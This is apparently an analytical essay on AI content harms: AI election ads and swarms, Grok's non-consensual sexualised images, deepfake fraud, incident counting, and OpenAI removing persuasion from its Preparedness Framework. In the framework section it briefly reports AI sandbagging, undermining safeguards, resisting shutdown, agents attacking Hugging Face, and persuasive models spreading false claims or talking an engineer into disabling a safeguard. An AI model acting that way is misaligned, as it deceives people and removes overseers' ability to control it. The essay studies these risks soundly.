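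The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested the forecast at a time when AI tools were better and political advertisers were spending far more on ads that used AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan research group that tracks political advertising, looked for these ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having its staff watch for AI visuals. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the $80 million is a minimum because AI often leaves no visible trace. The group had found only about $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 cycle.

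| Date of the 2026 count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | about $610,000 |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | about $490,000 |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | about $620,000 |
| Last weekend before the vote | close to 300 | over $187 million | about $620,000 |

Even the last total is less than 3% of ad spending for the cycle, assuming that both figures cover the same kinds of advertising. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts that spending at more than $7 billion. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of the ads found by October carried no disclaimer.

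AI can also save professional advertisers much more than the few hundred dollars Kapoor and Narayanan cite. Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, estimated that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to a second-hand account in IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Campaigns, unlike anonymous forgers, can also pay to reach a large audience. In the midterms, paid advertising therefore removed one of the main obstacles to generated disinformation, though viewers still might not believe what they saw, or care.

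Many of the ads were too absurd to deceive anyone. One showed several Democrats in ancient Greek armour, hiding in a Trojan horse and plotting to take over Michigan. Others were realistic. An ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, showed him laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11", though the ad carried an AI disclaimer. A Republican ad in Texas showed a generated version of James Talarico, another Democratic Senate candidate, reading out posts that the real Talarico had written years before. It is hard to decide whether that counts as deception, and sorting 78 cases into two halves may make such decisions look easier than they are.

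El-Sayed and Talarico both won. More than 90% of the money spent on AI ads supported Republicans, but the Democrats won in a landslide. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists from both parties described the ads as unmemorable or less pivotal than traditional ones. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expected the next cycle's ads to follow individual voters' behaviour online, which suggests that the targeting step has not yet been fully tested.

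These results do not prove that the ads failed, because polls had already predicted a Democratic victory and the ads may have narrowed or widened the margin. Ken Paxton's supporters ran an AI-generated video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won the Republican primary. He then lost the general election to Talarico after his side had used deepfakes again, but neither result shows what effect the videos had.

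### Why effects on votes are hard to measure

There is no good measurement of how many votes AI-generated content changed in the midterms. The strategists gave opinions, the Wesleyan figures measure spending, and the view counts from Canada measure only exposure. To estimate an effect on votes, researchers would need to know who saw which content and how similar people who did not see it behaved.

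Detecting small effects also requires very large studies. A deepfake campaign that moved a candidate's share by half a percentage point among the people exposed to it could decide some elections, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. A randomised experiment would need roughly 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference by the usual statistical standard. None of the election counts described here comes close to that design.

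The 2023 forecast was about deception on a scale that should have been hard to miss, so "no evidence of an effect" is a reasonable answer to it. That finding does not rule out smaller effects that could matter in a close race. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, said in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* that it was too early to judge whether the safeguards had worked. He called researchers' dependence on social media companies for data "problematic". Falsehoods in private messaging apps are even harder to track.

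Safeguards also make the record harder to interpret, since a quiet election may mean that the danger was small or that they contained it. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, ran from February to August 2026. Popular chatbots consistently resisted election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

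### Doubt about genuine recordings

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. For example, a mayor filmed taking a bribe could claim that AI made the video, and his supporters might gladly believe him. Counts of deepfakes would not include this case, because the video is real.

Kapoor and Narayanan list the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, among the real dangers of AI, separately from political misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier are less worried. They acknowledge limited evidence that such denials can work, but note that politicians used them before generative AI, as when Donald Trump questioned the *Access Hollywood* tape. They think partisanship and existing trust in the speaker matter more than the technology. Their argument is stronger for photographs,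 which people have retouched for over a century, than for a minute of video with matching speech, which few people could fake well until recently.

People can also doubt real footage when nobody has falsely claimed that it is fake. In May 2024 a video circulated of Rachael Maskell, a British MP, telling a crowd that the country must "keep going" with mass migration. Verdict reported that the clip looked AI-generated because her lips did not seem to match her words and the BBC logo appeared to move. It was a real recording from 2015 that people had misleadingly presented as recent.

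In a Turing Institute survey cited by UK Election Analysis' *The AI election that wasn't*, about 6% of respondents recalled encountering political deepfakes, but over 90% were concerned that deepfakes could increase distrust or manipulate opinion. In 2026, about 61% of people in the United States were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms (66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats).

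*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters see a particular candidate. If so, the main harm from election deepfakes is social disruption, and judging deepfakes by election results will underrate that harm. But warnings about deepfakes may also contribute to the distrust. Simon, Altay and Mercier note that excessive alarm about AI can make people trust accurate news less. Trust in the media and government was also falling before generative AI tools existed, and none of these surveys separates the effect of deepfakes from the effect of the warnings or the earlier decline.

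### Accounts that run themselves

The 2024 deepfakes were mostly single items that a person made and posted. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that large groups of AI agents working together are the greater danger. By its definition, the agents in a malicious swarm have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt in real time to people's responses. They need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

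While an ordinary botnet might post the same slogan 10,000 times, a swarm could maintain a thousand invented residents of one town who complain about parking for a year before any of them mentions a candidate. The strongest objection to the 2023 forecast is that AI makes content cheaper to produce without making it easier to reach people. Swarms address this objection because accounts that behave like neighbours could win real followers over time. By liking and repeating one another's views, these accounts could also make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, and people often adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think.

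In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered the related possibility that chatbots could befriend people on social media and later feed them misinformation, but set it aside as entirely speculative. Schroeder and colleagues also present their routes to harm as conditional. They acknowledge that in the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of this to the limits of human operators, which AI could remove. That may be true, but more productive operators could still reach the same 1% of users.

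Operations around the 2026 midterms still had trouble finding an audience. CNA, citing the analysis firm Graphika, reported that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. In early October, a Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts, boosted by more than 1,000 bots, to target the United States, Israel and the coming French elections. CNA described no agents adapting and coordinating with little human direction in either operation, so the two are poor tests of the swarm argument.

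An Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 found another way to reach readers. Its operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists, then placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, which already had audiences. This was only about seven articles a month since July 2025, far fewer than forecasters had feared. Most of the articles concerned relations between the United States and Iran and had little to do with the midterms.

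*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to Africa, where the more reassuring conclusions may not apply because they are based on evidence from wealthy countries. A successful swarm would be hard to find anywhere because it would look like ordinary people who happen to agree, so failing to find one is weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find viral deepfakes is that there are none. The 2025 paper proposes that platforms continuously monitor for statistically unusual coordination and submit to public audits, which would also make researchers less dependent on what the companies choose to share.

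## Sexual deepfakes and impersonation fraud

The harm from sexual deepfakes and impersonation fraud is easier to identify than the harm from election deepfakes, where researchers had to guess how many votes a fake might have changed. A woman whose neighbour has made a nude deepfake of her knows that she is a victim, and a company that has paid a fraudster knows how much it lost. The total number of victims is harder to determine.

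### What Grok allowed and how much of it there was

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Users of X, Musk's social network, can publicly send requests to Grok's account there. Newswav reported that on 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature that altered photographs of real people. They could have Grok remove someone's clothes, put the person in a bikini or change the pose to a sexual one. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users needed only a picture and a few words, and how some did this to photographs of children. Grok's account posted the results on X, so a single request both made a picture and published it.

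X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January. After both changes, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users had said that the subjects did not consent, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

The most quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok made on X comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. CCDH sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made there over 11 days and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. Scaled up to the full set, that gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH estimated that 23,338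 of these showed minors.

The New York Times (2026) made its own, deliberately cautious count and found 1.8 million sexualised images of women, 41% of the posts it reviewed. CCDH put the number showing women at almost 2 million, so much of the gap between the two totals probably comes from CCDH including men and children and covering a slightly longer period.

Each image in CCDH's sample represents about 231 on X, so the estimate for children rests on roughly 101 sampled images, and chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Sampling error hardly affects the estimate of 3 million, but some of those pictures may show people who asked for them, or people who do not exist. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs and did not determine whether anyone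 had consented.

Many people were depicted without their consent, and most were women. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week around the new year. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026), 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those showed people who presented as women. Google's Gemini model estimated that 2% of the subjects were 18 or younger.

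X was slow to remove the images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Images also stayed available at their direct web addresses after X had taken down the posts, so a victim who saw the post disappear could reasonably have thought the image was gone too.

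The marginal risk, meaning the harm that would not have happened without AI, was large, although Grok was not the only source. Hiring a professional was a cheap alternative to AI for the election fakes of 2024, but it was not realistic here. Even at $5 a picture, 3 million pictures would have cost $15 million, and few people would hire a retoucher to undress a classmate in a photo. The New York Times found that Grok produced more sexualised deepfakes in a few days than other websites had in their collections. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes for the research group AlgorithmWatch that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into it.

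### The investigations

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Other governments opened investigations of X, which have moved more slowly.

| Authority | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | X's duties on illegal content | Narrowed in October 2026; still open, with no provisional finding |
| European Commission | X's duty to assess and reduce risks | Opened in January 2026; undecided in early December |
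| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | X's use of personal data to make and publish the images | Opened in February 2026 |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator | Grok | Investigation under way in February 2026 |
| French criminal authorities | X | Raid on its Paris offices by February 2026 |

The last two entries come from European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026). The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced the Irish inquiry on 17 February. The inquiry covers people throughout the European Union, and European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global turnover.

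Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator has since set aside the part about children's access to pornography, because X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. Ofcom is still investigating whether X did enough to protect people in the UK from illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X did not, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it decides. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block a site.

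A gap in the UK's Online Safety Act kept Ofcom from investigating images that people made in the separate Grok app. So far, informal pressure has changed the product more than any formal finding has. After talks with Ofcom, the company blocked the app's users from generating images of real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom reported in October that the company had later stopped UK users from making or viewing pornography with the app.

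The European case depends on whether X should have anticipated the problem. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its risk assessment.

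### Where the laws intervene

Legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all acted against intimate deepfakes, but they intervene at different stages between the tool that creates a deepfake and the person who sees it.

The US Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and it explicitly covers computer-made forgeries. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This rule took effect four months too late for the people in the Grok pictures, and it helps only victims who know that the image exists. The act does not ban making the image or supplying the tool.

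English law also covers the person who makes the image. Since January 2024, it has been an offence to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, or threaten to, even if the image only appears to show them. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to create such an image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create it. Making indecent images of children, including computer-made ones, was already illegal. A man who makes a fake nude image of a colleague without her consent now commits a crime even if he keeps it on his phone and she never finds out. Platforms have duties too, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

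Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale, supply or use of AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate material of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers must also build in adequate safeguards, such as detection of abuse. The ban therefore covers systems with many other uses, such as Grok, as well as apps built for undressing people. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

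The ban's wording may still exclude many of the Grok pictures on X. According to Faisal, it covers images of adults that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the Grok pictures showed people in bikinis, including Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, whose case helped provoke the ban. Whether the ban covers such pictures will depend on how authorities and courts interpret it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

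Enforcement started unevenly. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that on the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline.

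Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. She has a point about X, since the Digital Services Act already required the company to deal with the risk. Her objection is weaker for the small websites, because she relies on a risk-assessment duty that applies only to very large platforms.

### Fraud with a borrowed face

In January 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in London. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call on which everyone else, including the officer and several colleagues, was a deepfake. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, before he checked with head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February, and Arup confirmed in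 May that it was the victim.

Fraudsters have long impersonated executives by email, but in this case the email alone had failed. The faces on the call overcame a justified suspicion, so the fraud seems to have succeeded because of AI. An ordinary phone call to the officer, on a number the company already had, would probably have stopped the first transfer.

Official statistics are less clear about how much fraud depends on AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded nearly $21 billion in reported losses for 2025. It counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4% of the total. The true share could be higher, because people who send money to a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. It could also be lower if some of the complaints were about fake "AI trading" schemes that used no AI-generated content.

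European figures do not separate AI-enabled scams from other scams. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has estimated that Europeans lose more than €4 billion a year to online financial scams of every kind, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. In December 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. It found millions of deceptive adverts that had appeared billions of times, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Some used AI to show public figures claiming to have grown rich from an investment, but the Commission did not say what share of the adverts did this.

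Meta categorically rejects the findings. It says it has removed more than 159 million scam adverts since last year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. If that is right, it removed almost 13 million only after someone reported them.

As in the US midterms, advertisers could pay to have their fakes shown to people. The Commission wants Meta to check who pays for adverts, which would work against scams with or without generated content.

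### What incident databases count

People who rank content harm first often point to incident counts. Deepfakes and impersonation scams make up many recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports, mostly news articles, about events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories.

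But counting entries can mislead because they differ greatly in scale. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is a single entry for about 3 million images, and a voice-cloning scam that took one family's savings would also be a single entry.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a database gains 300 incidents in a year and 150 of them, or 50%, are about generated content. If the editors gave 100 of the people in the Grok pictures separate entries instead of one shared entry, the share would rise to 62% with no change in what happened. If they counted each image as an incident, the share would be close to 100%.

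News coverage determines which incidents are recorded. Reporters wrote about Grok partly because the pictures included singers and politicians, while a company that has paid a fraudster may prefer to keep quiet. A harm that builds up slowly, such as a decline in hiring, may never produce an event to report. Platforms can also stop researchers from studying harms, which makes those harms hard to count.

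Errors are also introduced when one account repeats another's figures. The OECD's entry, which was written by software, presents all 3 million images as non-consensual, although CCDH had not determined consent. Vergnolle refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's figure was a central estimate of sexualised images that probably showed children, and nobody had checked how many met the legal definition. Neither mistake makes the episode less serious, but anyone using these accounts to add up incidents would repeat both.

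The most important omission from incident counts is harms that have not happened. The OECD monitor partly allows for this by recording hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, but somebody still has to notice the event and write about it. A database kept in 1944 would have had no entries for nuclear war. Incident counts are good for showing that a kind of harm exists and for revealing new kinds early, but a lack of entries does not show that a danger is small.

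### Why these harms might come first

The case for putting these harms first can be made without incident counts, because sexual deepfakes and cloned voices are certain harms that already hurt people every day. They also fall unequally: most of the people digitally undressed on X were women, and they had no say in how X or xAI designed the feature. If society waits for larger dangers to become clear before acting, the same people will keep being harmed in the meantime.

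These harms are also easier to prevent than most, which makes them a good place to start. X restricted its feature within about two weeks of launching it, and could have done so before the launch. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that the team in charge of preventing major harms at Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. Hiring a few more would not have taken anything away from research on bioweapons.

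The usual reply is that each event can do only limited harm. A forged picture can wreck someone's life, but it cannot kill thousands of people. Arup's $25 million loss was enormous for a single fraud, but it was only a fortieth of California's threshold for catastrophe. The harm from a pathogen or an attack on a power grid has no comparable limit. On this view, certainty about a harm makes it easier to prove but no more severe.

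The reply is correct about single events but less convincing about totals. In 11 days, one company's decision turned a harm with a single victim into a harm with perhaps a million or more, and copies of the pictures may circulate for years. This could be counted as one event or as 3 million, depending on the method.

Even so, at €4 billion a year, all online financial scams in Europe, with or without AI, would take 25 years to cost €100 billion. A €1 trillion disaster with a 0.4% chance of happening each year would have the same expected annual cost as the scams. Whether to rank the disaster higher on money alone therefore depends on whether one thinks its chance is well above or far below that. This comparison leaves out the sexual images because nobody has a sensible price for them.

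The outcome of the Grok case also matters to people who worry most about catastrophe. Vergnolle points out that child sexual abuse material is more clearly illegal than almost any other content. She argues that if regulators cannot get a company to prevent it, they are unlikely to do better with disinformation or addictive design. The same concern applies to dangers that are harder to recognise and that a company would have to prevent on the first attempt. X tried twice to restrict the feature, and Grok still produced the images after the second attempt.

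## OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

X published three annual risk reports that never listed Grok as a risk. OpenAI was more open when it stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and it gave reasons. It made the change in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, had covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and the ability of models to act on their own.

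Persuasion was the risk on OpenAI's first list closest to content harm, because a model persuades people through the text and speech it generates. Persuasive ability can also grow from one model to the next, as hacking skill can. OpenAI kept tracking hacking but dropped persuasion, mainly because of how it had defined a severe harm.

### How the list changed

| First version, December 2023 | Second version, April 2025 |
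|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biology and chemistry tracked; nuclear and radiological weapons moved to research |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to research |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| "Unknown unknowns" | No longer a category |

AI self-improvement is a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Autonomous replication is the ability to survive, make copies of itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI also added two research categories, one for "sandbagging", when a model does worse in a safety test than it would in real use, and one for undermining a model's safeguards.

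When OpenAI tracks a risk, it commits to running automated tests for it before releasing a model. Staff decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. They write up the results, and a group of internal leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs closer study, for example by outside experts. A "High" rating means that the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" rating means that the model opens a new route to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place even during development. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

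OpenAI promises less for a research category. It will study how the harm might happen, work on better tests and publish summaries where it can. The framework does not make even these commitments for persuasion, and OpenAI no longer has a threshold for how persuasive a new model can be.

Fortune (2025) reported that several AI safety and security experts praised the new version's clearer categories and its attention to autonomous replication, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, voiced concerns. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it can release a model with High capability if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

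### Five criteria, two abilities

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar document from Meta. The table gives shortened versions of OpenAI's definitions. OpenAI has not published a criterion-by-criterion assessment of persuasion or long-range autonomy, so the verdicts in the last two columns are an outside interpretation of those definitions.

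| Criterion | Definition | Persuasion | Long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars | Only if it reaches very many people | Yes, almost by definition |
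| Net new | Nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes for small groups, less clearly for governments | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Disputed | Depends on the attack |

Persuasion could meet the first and third criteria. Suppose that during an epidemic, a group runs chatbots that talk a million people out of a vaccine they would otherwise have taken. If going unvaccinated raises each person's chance of dying by 0.3 percentage points, about 3,000 more people would die. This path to harm is easy to describe, but the group has to persuade a million people, while one person with a pathogen might not need to persuade anyone.

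The harm from persuasion is harder to measure. An experiment can show that a chatbot shifts opinions about vaccines on a rating scale, but not how many people will miss their appointment as a result. Tests for biological weapons have a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages, from the first idea to release, and treats the answers as a sign of the danger, without having anyone build a weapon. If an indirect measure is acceptable for biological weapons, the lack of a direct one is not enough by itself to rule out tracking persuasion.

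A risk counts as net new if AI lowers the cost of causing the harm or lets a new kind of actor cause it, so cheap mass conversation seems to qualify. A million ten-minute conversations take about 167,000 hours, which would cost about $3.3 million in wages at $20 an hour. A government or a large campaign could have paid that in 2021, but a dozen activists could not.

Long-range autonomy does at least as well on these criteria, since by OpenAI's definition a model that has it can carry out a grave attack without human direction. OpenAI says it left long-range autonomy among the research categories because it does not yet have a mature account of how the harm would come about. That judgement was defensible in April 2025, but it looked much weaker after the company's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The demotion was also milder than persuasion's, since OpenAI still requires a report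 on safeguards against a model causing severe harm on its own if that model rates High in any tracked category.

OpenAI seems to have applied the criteria more generously to AI self-improvement than to persuasion. Faster research would cause harm only indirectly, and OpenAI tracks it because new dangers might emerge faster than its staff could detect and control them. It gives no figure for deaths or financial losses when describing that danger. Persuasion could also cause harm indirectly, for instance if a model talked an engineer into switching off a safeguard. OpenAI partly acknowledges this by including successful "social engineering", meaning tricking people into giving access or information, in its definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore still counts the ability to manipulate people, but only as part of a larger attack.

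### A problem for society

OpenAI's main argument is that many of the challenges of AI persuasion require solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It also says that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, and it mentions its definition of severe harm but does not say which criterion persuasion fails. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, lists where OpenAI would deal with persuasion instead. The company restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and sets rules for its models in the Model Spec, a public guide to how they should behave. It also supports C2PA, an industry group working on ways to show where a picture or recording came from, and state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

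There is a good case for this approach, because the ability to persuade is useful. A model that explains evidence well will sometimes change people's minds, and a doctor might want it to persuade a patient to stop smoking. A test of persuasiveness cannot distinguish these uses from fraud. The harm depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and with how large an audience, and most of that can be seen only after release.

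But the argument does not distinguish persuasion from the risks OpenAI kept. OpenAI's table of safeguards for biology and cybersecurity also includes society-level solutions, such as helping to improve pandemic preparedness and public policy on cyberdefence, but OpenAI treats these as additions to testing its models. The support for C2PA is also poorly suited to persuasion. A label that identifies a generated photograph could help a voter who thinks the photograph is real, but it does little for someone who was persuaded by a chatbot's arguments and knew from the start that it was a chatbot.

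In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects most strongly to the removal of the highest persuasion threshold, Critical. In the framework's first version, a model reached Critical if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with weaker persuasion, but doubts that any public response could cope with persuasion as strong as Critical describes. He thinks a preparedness document should cover dangers long before they arrive, and that OpenAI's approach in effect waits until they do.

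He infers that persuasion failed the last criterion because its harms are not immediate and can, in theory, be repaired. He grants that the criterion has a sensible purpose, since people can often deal with a slow harm after it starts. But he argues that persuasion can prevent repair, because people a model has convinced will not want to undo the effect, and a sufficiently persuasive model might even convince them that it was not persuasive.

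This last possibility is a reason to test persuasion before release. In a randomised experiment, researchers can compare people who talked to the model with people who did not, so they do not have to trust their own impression of it. No model in the published experiments comes close to convincing almost anyone of anything, so Mowshowitz's argument is about future systems. It is still relevant to the framework, because OpenAI also set Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity before any of its models had reached them.

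Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI demoting autonomy and dropping "unknown unknowns". He thinks both changes leave OpenAI guarding only against dangers it can already describe in detail. OpenAI can revise the framework when a new danger becomes clear, but he considers that a poor substitute for assuming in advance that the list is incomplete.

The Model Spec does not fully replace tracking either, because it covers how a model should behave, while a capability test measures what the model could do if someone got around the rules. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI acknowledged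 its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

### What the experiments found

OpenAI made its decision before the most informative experiments appeared. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom across three studies. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The researchers tested 19 models across 707 political issues and compared the results with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

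The researchers wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive. Further training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions to the model increased it by up to 27%. These are relative gains, so on a shift of 8 points, a 27% increase adds about 2 points. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the participant mattered less, with tailoring adding less than a point on average. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, they estimated a shift of about 16 points, and about 26 among people who had initially disagreed with the statement.

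The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false. The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with about 16% on average. A campaign that simply chose the most persuasive version of a chatbot could therefore spread a good deal of false information without intending to. The results don't show that the models persuaded people because of the false claims, since a model that makes more claims also makes more true ones.

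The study supports both sides of the argument about OpenAI's framework. It shows that a company can measure persuasion before release and that its training choices strongly affect how persuasive a model is. But it also found that extra training could make a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. If so, a campaign could build a persuasive model even if OpenAI refused to release one, which supports the view that persuasion needs a response from society as a whole.

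In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Expert opponents make this a more useful test of the "net new" criterion, because a campaign with enough money could always hire canvassers. If AI beats the best of them, it offers something that money could not buy before, rather than just matching them at a lower cost. The donations also matter because they show people acting on what they have heard, while a rating on a scale costs the participant nothing.

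The importance of "nearly three times" depends on the starting rate, though. If canvassers persuade 2 people in 100 to give, AI would persuade about 6 at three times that rate, whereas if canvassers persuade 25, AI would persuade about 75. Giving to a cause is also very different from acting against one's own interest, which was the standard in OpenAI's old Critical threshold.

The old High threshold, which Mowshowitz describes as roughly the skill of someone who can bring about nationwide change, is a closer match. A system that beats debate champions may or may not have that skill. Under its first framework, OpenAI would have had to decide whether its own models had reached that level and publish a rating. Its framework has not required that decision since April 2025.

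### From a study to public life

People who change their minds in a study might not have done so at home. Researchers pay participants to have a conversation that most people would never start, which removes the problem of reaching people that limited most election deepfakes. Participants also hear only one side, whereas a voter in a real campaign might talk to one party's chatbot and soon afterwards see the other party's advert or argue about the conversation with her brother.

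The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues returned to some of the participants in the 2025 study after a month, roughly 40% of the original shift remained, which is still more than many people would expect from a single chat. Some participants may also have changed their ratings because they could tell what the researchers were looking for. And people might not have had firm views on many of the 707 issues, as they would about a party they have supported for 20 years.

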